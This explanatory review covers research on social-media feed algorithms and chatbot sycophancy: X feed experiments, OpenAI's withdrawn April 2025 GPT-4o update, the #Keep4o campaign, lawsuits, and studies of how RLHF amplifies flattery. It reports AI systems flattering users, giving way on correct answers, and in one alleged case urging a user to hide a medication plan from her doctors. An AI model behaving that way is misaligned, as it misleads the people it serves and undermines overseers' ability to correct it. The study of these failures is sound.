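The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise. The first could plausibly be anything from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. For comparison, Piccardi and colleagues calculate that Americans' feelings towards the other party cool by about 2 degrees every three years.

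Short surveys inside the feed also found changes in mood. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness about 4 points lower, and those who saw more hostile posts rated both higher by similar amounts. The survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the changes were probably short-lived. But that survey asked how often people had felt each emotion on social media over the past week, with five possible answers, so it may have been too coarse to detect the same effect.

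A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that these results differ from Facebook's because changing the political leaning of what people see does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. The numbers are consistent with this. Nyhan and colleagues' treatment reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of what people saw. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile political posts by 91 per cent, for people whose feeds had been about one-tenth such posts.

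The experiment on X also tested whether making people more hostile would increase engagement. Showing people more or fewer hostile posts did not significantly change how long they spent on X, how often they visited, or how often they liked and reshared posts. Hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones. The feed could therefore somewhat change how people felt about their opponents, but X had little engagement to gain from this, at least over one week. Political posts as a whole did draw more engagement than other posts, so an algorithm that promoted them for that reason would also promote a good deal of hostility.

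### Switching the algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments removed the algorithm from the feeds of people who had already been using it, often for years. Removing it would have had no effect if the algorithm had changed those people early on and the change had stuck, or if it had never changed anyone. To distinguish these cases, researchers need people who have not been using the algorithm.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching X's algorithmic feed on and of switching it off. In 2023, X let users choose between this feed and a chronological one that showed only posts from accounts they followed. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues paid participants to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people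 completed the study. They could compare participants who switched in either direction with similar users who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | Up 0.14 s.d. | Down 0.06 s.d. (not significant) |
| Views on policy and current events | 0.12 s.d. more conservative | No significant change |
| Party identification and dislike of the other party | No significant change | No significant change |
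| Following conservative activists | Up 0.18 s.d. | No significant change |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who didn't switch. Those who switched were also more likely to rank issues such as immigration and crime as priorities, and less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. According to a statement from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which could take much longer than several weeks to change.

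Gauthier and colleagues also found that the algorithm showed conservative posts somewhat more often than the chronological feed did. It showed more posts from political activists on both sides and less than half as many from news organizations. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, but those who switched it off kept the accounts they already followed.

This could explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect on opinions. Someone who follows an activist after seeing her posts in the algorithmic feed will still see her posts after switching back to the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that after seven weeks with the algorithm, a user's chronological feed contained about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than it would have otherwise. They point out that experiments in which people left Facebook entirely,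 and so stopped seeing the accounts they followed, have found some political effects. Leaving reduced polarization in 2018 and seemed to reduce support for Trump in 2020, though the 2020 result missed the researchers' own threshold for significance.

The evidence for lasting influence is indirect, because no participant switched the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again. The people who switched it off had mostly been using it before the study, and Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence by comparing them with people who had chosen the chronological feed. This second group was older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may also have differed in personality. The results also come from one platform in one summer, and X could have changed its algorithm during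 the study without the researchers knowing.

An algorithm's influence can also persist through the list of accounts a user follows. Those accounts may keep appearing in his feed and influencing him even if he would not follow them again today. The man in the example might have come to want more conservative politics, or he might just never have unfollowed the accounts. The experiment shows a lasting change in what people see and a shift in their opinions after seven weeks, but it doesn't establish a lasting change in what they want.

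The difference may not matter much to a company that relies on its users for correction. If the company switched its algorithm off for existing users, it would see no change in their opinions and could easily conclude that the algorithm had never influenced them. It would learn more by testing it on people who had not used it before.

### Habits and later wants

A feed can gain clicks while serving users' stated preferences poorly, even if it has not changed those preferences. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted to see and found that users did not prefer the political posts the ranking selected.

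To measure whether a feed changes what people want, researchers would have to alter some people's feeds for a while, then give everyone the same choices and compare what the two groups chose. None of the experiments on Facebook, YouTube or X did this.

The closest direct evidence concerns how much people use social media overall. In economics, a good is habit-forming if using it today makes people want more of it tomorrow. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested whether social media is habit-forming by paying people to cut down on it for a limited time. Participants still used it less after the payments stopped, as one would expect if it is habit-forming.

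This finding is more relevant to the worry about influence than a change in political opinion is, because platforms measure and reward use. But wanting more time on an app is different from wanting more extreme content on it, and people can form a habit they would rather not have. If a company asked them whether they were happy with how much they used the app, some would say no, even though their usage figures suggested they were satisfied.

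### Weeks, years and whole populations

An effect too small to detect over three months could become large over several years. Suppose a feed moves its users by 0.03 s.d. every three months, well within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out. If every shift lasts, the total after five years is 0.6 s.d., enough to move a person from the median to about the 73rd percentile. But if half of the accumulated shift fades every three months, the total never exceeds 0.06 s.d. A three-month experiment would find 0.03 s.d. in both cases. The long-run effect depends mostly on how fast influence fades, and a single survey at the end of an experiment can't measure that.

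Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If a feed moved one user in a hundred by one standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average shift would be 0.01 standard deviations. Only about 1 per cent of the viewing histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues collected were far-right, and an ordinary sample would include few such people. Nyhan and colleagues looked for differences between many kinds of users and found none, but Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out a small, highly susceptible group.

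A longer or larger experiment of the same kind would still miss any effect that reaches both groups. Suppose a platform's algorithm rewards angry posts, and politicians respond by becoming angrier everywhere, including on television. People with the normal feed and people with an altered one will both live with angrier politicians, so the experiment will find no difference between them, although the algorithm has affected them all. Liu and colleagues note a similar limit in their own work, which left the supply of videos largely fixed, whereas video creators on a real platform respond to what gets watched.

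These gaps leave room for large effects, but the unmeasured effects might well be zero, and some signs suggest that slow effects are modest. Nyhan and colleagues found that people's responses to a change in their feed did not differ by how many years they had been on Facebook. This is only a weak test, because it does not measure the total effect of past use. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies that followed real YouTube viewers over many months and found that, on average, their consumption of radical videos did not increase. Consumption should have increased if recommendations were steadily making the typical viewer want more extreme content.

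## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, its chatbot. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because it flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI then published two accounts of what had gone wrong. In November, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times published a third, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Together, the accounts trace users' feedback from the thumbs-up button through training and testing to the decision to release the update.

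### What went into the update

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company normally updates a model. Engineers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. Engineers then train it with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score its answers. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

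The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 6 points and a flattering one 5, while signals that track what users like give them 5 and 8. If the second kind of signal has a tenth of the total weight, the honest answer scores 5.9 and the flattering one 5.3. At two tenths, the honest answer still leads, 5.8 to 5.6, but at three tenths the flattering answer leads, 5.9 to 5.7. Three changes that each added a tenth would all pass when tested separately, but together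 they would make the flattering answer score higher.

OpenAI has not said what its primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had, and it called its explanation an early assessment. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a similar but more definite explanation. It reports that teams at the company concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI had also seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

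### The decision to release it

Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on separate groups of users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the clear winner was a version called HH internally. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new training. OpenAI says that its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better.

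The company's other tests missed the problem for a different reason. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, but none of those OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for it in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

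Some expert testers did notice something, and said the model felt slightly off. These testers talk to each new model in what the company calls a "vibe check". They know the Model Spec well, and their job is to judge the model's behaviour by it, not to say whether they enjoyed the conversation.

The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. But if the employees are right, OpenAI knew more before the release than its account suggests.

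OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions outweighed good test results and satisfied users. It released HH and later called that the wrong decision.

### Who caught the fault

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

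On a favourable reading, correction worked. A bad version reached hundreds of millions of people, users objected, and OpenAI removed it within days. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. This is evidence against the idea that a system rewarded for approval will win over the people meant to correct it.

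The feedback OpenAI measured before release favoured HH. The objections came from testers and from people complaining in public, and neither group contributed to the A/B test's scores. If the company had relied on ratings and return visits alone, it would have had no reason to withdraw the model.

The public complaints about HH may not contradict the earlier A/B tests, in which users liked it. A/B tests measure averages, whereas the complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users. The company has not said whether HH's ratings fell after the release, so most users may have continued to like it. The complaints also gave people information that test users lacked. A user who is told that her business plan is brilliant may believe it, but she will find it harder to believe after seeing screenshots of strangers being told the same about much worse plans.

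The flattery was also crude enough to make fun of, which probably helped. OpenAI described the version it restored, known internally as GG and in use since late March, as more balanced. Yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that these included GG. OpenAI withdrew HH within days but had left GG in place for a month.

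The people judging GG could see that it was sycophantic, and Altman had acknowledged the problem in public. OpenAI decided to keep it anyway because it was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding.

The first signs of trouble had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman found the messages puzzling and asked colleagues to look into them. These users would have raised a count of satisfied customers, and it took someone outside the conversations to recognize their emails as a warning.

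HH's test shows that users' approval no longer matched OpenAI's own standard of quality, but none of this shows that GPT-4o had changed what people wanted. Flattery can please a first-time user as easily as a regular one, so HH could have won without altering anyone's preferences. Whether preferences had shifted became a more serious question when OpenAI later tried to withdraw GPT-4o.

### Rewarding the longer term

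OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared a few days before the fuller one. In it, OpenAI blamed the failure on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would now weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This might help with flattery that people enjoy at first and soon find tiresome. But HH's users also came back more often, so HH had also done better on at least one measure that went beyond a single answer. And as the simulated recommenders showed, a longer horizon can increase the reward for changing the user.

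In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. The company also said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to.

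A return visit is some evidence that a user finds ChatGPT useful, but people also return because they depend on it. OpenAI said in the same statement that it was working on better measures of real-world usefulness and on tools to detect emotional distress. These could help distinguish usefulness from dependence, but they will make a difference only if the company is willing to act on them when they conflict with the number of returning users.

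### Cooler answers and a usage target

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, later found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations.

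Many users thought GPT-5 was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. They protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Experts and users reached opposite conclusions about the change, but they could both be right, since a model can be safer for people in distress and also less pleasant to talk to.

In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was moving some sensitive or emotional conversations to other models, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. In October, Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that users could soon choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was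 not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

This target was consistent with the August statement, in which OpenAI had rejected time spent as a measure but kept return visits. But it gave staff a strong reason to treat complaints about coldness as a problem with the product. Making ChatGPT either more helpful or more sycophantic could raise daily use, and nothing in the reporting shows that OpenAI met the target through sycophancy.

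OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. In its notice, OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from people who preferred the old model had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts this at about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

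The campaign kept GPT-4o available for about six more months and influenced the models that replaced it. Users' attachment, whatever its cause, therefore affected correction in practice. A flawed model is harder to replace when people will fight to keep it, even if neither the model nor its developer planned this. OpenAI still eventually retired GPT-4o against its supporters' wishes.

### Changed preferences or ordinary ones

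*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a 2026 study of successive GPT models, mentions one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. The study itself treats the #Keep4o protest as something close to grief. If that is right, the protest is an example of an AI system influencing the people meant to correct it, because GPT-4o changed its users and they then used their voice as customers to protect it.

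A more ordinary explanation is that people liked a product and objected when the company took it away. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One creative professional said that losing it without notice was a huge blow to business. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than others to make claims about users' rights (28 per cent compared with 15 per cent), but not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. Part of the anger was therefore probably about having no say, which people might feel about any product they had paid for.

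In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the hashtag for eight months and collected 61,846 posts. An AI model sorted them by users' reasons for keeping GPT-4o. About 23,000 posts contained a reason, and each could count towards two categories.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
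| Style and quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized help and shared history | 11% |

The first and last reasons depend on a relationship or a way of working that users built up over time, so they fit the idea that using GPT-4o changed people. The second could be a taste they already had. But even a relationship is weak evidence of a preference shift. Someone who was lonely before she tried ChatGPT may have become attached to it because it gave her the patient listener she had always wanted.

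The posts also can't show how common any of these motives were among users. Wu's 61,846 posts came from only 6,270 accounts, and Lai's came from 381. People who post under a campaign's hashtag care more than most users do, and they may exaggerate for an audience.

A better test would compare people who had used GPT-4o for months with similar people who had never used it. Both groups would talk to GPT-4o and its replacement without knowing which was which. If newcomers also preferred GPT-4o, its appeal would seem to come from an ordinary taste for warmth. If only experienced users preferred it, using it had probably shaped their preference. Even then, the preference might partly reflect skill with the model, since people in the posts Lai analysed described spending a lot of time learning its quirks.

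### The study of 981 users

OpenAI had already worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study whether ChatGPT makes people dependent. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

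After adjusting for each person's starting level, the researchers found that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study, and spent less time with other people. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot, so the results don't show that heavier use caused the harm. A person whose life got worse during those four weeks might have used ChatGPT more as a result.

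The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues say the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

The random assignment does support some conclusions about design, though they are hard to interpret. At the same amount of daily use, people with either voice version were less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, and this advantage faded with heavier use. But the voice versions also led people to use the chatbot for longer, so comparing people with equal usage partly undoes the randomization.

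The study is even weaker evidence about sycophancy. It took place in autumn 2024, before HH or GG existed, and no group used a more flattering model than another. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, whereas the people in the most worrying reports talked to ChatGPT for hours a day.

OpenAI's own A/B test is better evidence of an effect on behaviour than the correlations in the study. Such tests normally assign users at random, so if employees described the result correctly, HH itself caused people to return more often. The test doesn't show whether they returned because HH was more useful, because they had started to depend on it, or because they enjoyed the praise.

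### Allegations in court

By November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. OpenAI separately estimated, from conversations after GPT-5's release, that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Neither figure shows how many of these crises the chatbot caused, since some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway.

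Several families have sued OpenAI. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), although other reports count 12. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot is a product, and so subject to product liability law, or a service, as OpenAI maintains.

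In April, a federal judge allowed a separate suit over a murder-suicide to continue alongside a related case in state court. He ruled on whether the two cases overlapped too much, not on whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI has denied tuning its model for engagement, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Users Launch Movement to Save Most Sycophantic Version of ChatGPT*. In the lawsuits, it has argued that a chatbot's output is free speech and is not covered by product liability law.

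In one recent lawsuit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her medication and urged her not to tell her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* stresses that the claims are unproven and that OpenAI had not yet answered them in court. If the claims are true, the model won the user's approval and also kept her plan from people who could have objected and had never talked to it.

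## Raters' preference for agreement and how training amplifies it

OpenAI's April 2025 update showed that a model trained partly on users' approval can become flattering within a single release. Two claims about how this happens are easy to confuse. The first is that raters reward flattery, so a model trained on their ratings learns to flatter. The second is that flattery makes raters worse at correcting the model. Each claim needs its own evidence, because raters could always reward flattery without becoming any worse at correcting the model.

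### Early evidence from rating data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbots often apologized and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. The chatbots also praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it.

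To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. But the preference was mild, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

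The researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and generated answers that agreed with them as convincingly as possible. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above corrections that gave no explanation 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if the correction explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also favoured the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Raters who preferred a well-written falsehood may just have found it convincing, since they had not written the questions and so were not being flattered.

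Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the answer the model scored highest, out of up to 32, reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured, but some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

### How a small preference grows

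Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when optimization makes a model more sycophantic and when it makes it less so. Take a prompt x in which the user states a false belief. Before RLHF, the model gives each possible answer y with probability π_base(y|x), and the reward model gives that answer a score r(x, y). RLHF looks for the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The exact solution is:

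π_β(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here β is the strength of optimization, which is larger when the penalty is weaker, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights answers the model could already give, and the weight grows exponentially with the score.

Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The change in the rate of agreement is the covariance of A and e^(βr) among the original model's answers, divided by Z. So agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a larger average weight e^(βr) than correcting ones.

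Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting answer, and the original model agrees 30 per cent of the time. The odds of agreement start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and training multiplies them by e^(0.5β). The table also shows what happens if agreeing answers score 0.5 lower.

| Optimization strength β | Agreement if agreeing answers score 0.5 higher | Agreement if agreeing answers score 0.5 lower |
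|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% |
| 4 | 76% | 5% |

In the usual formula for reward models, a gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing answer about 62 times in 100. This fairly weak preference can produce a model that endorses the false belief three-quarters of the time. But if raters choose the correction 62 times in 100, the same training nearly eliminates the agreement, so RLHF does not inevitably produce flattery.

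The result also depends on how often the model agrees at the start. A model that initially agrees 1 per cent of the time would reach only 7 per cent at strength 4. Earlier training that makes a model confident in the facts, whatever the user believes, therefore gives some protection.

Real scores vary from answer to answer. Under weak optimization only the averages matter, and agreement rises when agreeing answers have the higher mean score, but under strong optimization a few very high scores can determine the result. For example, suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while nine in ten correcting answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Agreeing answers have the higher mean, 1 against 0.3, and at strength 0.5 their share rises from 30 to 34 per cent. At strength 4 it falls to about 0.1 per cent, because optimization now overwhelmingly favours the rare corrections that score 3. Rare but very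 high-scoring flattery could have the opposite effect, so a developer can't safely infer the result of heavy training from a light trial run.

### From raters' choices to reward scores

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in scores to the choices raters make between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the agreeing answer, then average over all pairs. If the reward model fits the raters perfectly, this average equals the mean gap in scores. Even if the fit is imperfect, a large enough average guarantees that the gap favours agreement.

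Light training can reduce agreement even when raters pick the agreeing answer more often than not. Suppose they pick it 60 per cent of the time in nine-tenths of pairs, but only 1 per cent of the time in the remaining tenth, where the flattery is outrageous. They choose agreement in 54 per cent of cases overall, but their strong dislike of the worst flattery outweighs their mild preference for agreement elsewhere. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are therefore slightly negative, so light training would reduce it.

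Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes cause much of the bias, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that using separate raters would produce less sycophantic models, but did not test this.

They also propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights e^(βr) of agreeing and correcting answers. No penalty is needed if m₁ is smaller than m₀. In the example with the constant gap, the penalty is 0.5 at every strength β, which cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 30 per cent. This correction departs less from the ordinary result of RLHF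 than any other way of preventing a rise in agreement.

The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that was already there. It also needs a detector that can tell during training whether an answer endorses a false belief, which is hard when the endorsement is only implied. Training could exploit the detector's mistakes, as it can with any proxy. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty without testing it, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

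The researchers tested the theory of amplification using prompts in which a user suggests an answer or challenges one the model has given. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers then sampled N answers to each prompt from a different model and kept the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher mean score and decreased on those where correcting answers did, as the theory predicts.

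These percentages are less certain than the direction of the effect. The researchers produced the two kinds of answer by instructing a model either to support the user or to be accurate, so the reward models may have responded partly to differences in style. The reward models were also small by the standards of commercial systems. At least one prompt asked for the model's favourite colour, so it gave the model nothing to correct.

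### Where raters favour agreement

Agreement is appropriate when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated claims that deserved agreement from claims that didn't. They used an AI grader to assess how well supported each user's claim was and then rate how agreeable each response was from 0 to 6. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of human judges 92 per cent of the time on whether a response agreed inappropriately.

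They applied the grader to HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Chatbot Arena contains votes from people who compare two models' answers on a public website. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

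| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Both responses were equally agreeable in 40 per cent of comparisons in HH-RLHF, 52 per cent in Chatbot Arena and 70 per cent in Community Alignment. When one response was more agreeable, raters in HH-RLHF chose it about 59 per cent of the time. That is close to the 62 per cent in the worked example, but the HH-RLHF comparisons include many claims that deserved agreement.

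Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is localized and often largest where agreement is appropriate. This weakens the simple explanation that people generally like flattery and models learn it from them. But the conclusion fits Chatbot Arena less well than the other two datasets, because the largest margin in the table comes from Chatbot Arena users who made invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena users normally vote on answers to their own questions, so this result would be expected if people judge answers to themselves less well than answers to others, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

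Rewarding a model for agreeing with users who are right may also teach it to agree with everyone. The researchers did not train a model on these datasets, so they can't say how often this happens.

An AI judge that replaces human raters may also favour sycophancy. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge do so. They asked Claude to write grading instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

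They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges that followed either these instructions or instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to express the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for the others. The difference was 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and grew at each later check, which is consistent with amplification. But the effect is small, and the researchers had picked the values to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random gave differences in both directions.

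### What flattery does to its recipients

Rating datasets record which answers people choose, but not how the answers affect them afterwards. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They instructed the chatbot to treat some participants' behaviour as reasonable and justified, and other participants' behaviour as unreasonable and unjustified. Another 804 people read about an invented conflict and one AI response to it, then answered questions as if the conflict were theirs.

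| Effect of the flattering version | Invented conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (7-point scale) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict (7-point scale) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People who got the flattering version also trusted the AI more. The flattering and critical versions were described as objective or fair about equally often, so people who got the flattering one don't seem to have recognized the flattery. The researchers found no personal trait, including attitudes to AI, that significantly changed the effects.

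This is good evidence that people reward flattery. It also shows that a short conversation can affect how people judge their own behaviour and what they intend to do about it. But the comparison group talked to a chatbot told to condemn them, and no group talked to a neutral one, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. It is also unclear who was right in the conflicts from participants' own lives, so a person who felt more justified was not necessarily mistaken. And the researchers measured intentions immediately, not whether anyone later apologized.

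The experiments also don't show that exposure to flattery makes people like flattery more. Each person rated only the AI they had just encountered, and the two groups never judged the same new answers afterwards.

Flattery could affect later ratings without changing anyone's taste. If people who enjoy it return more often and people who dislike it leave, its average rating will rise. A developer who looked only at that average could wrongly conclude that people had come to like flattery more.

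### Approval in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

 

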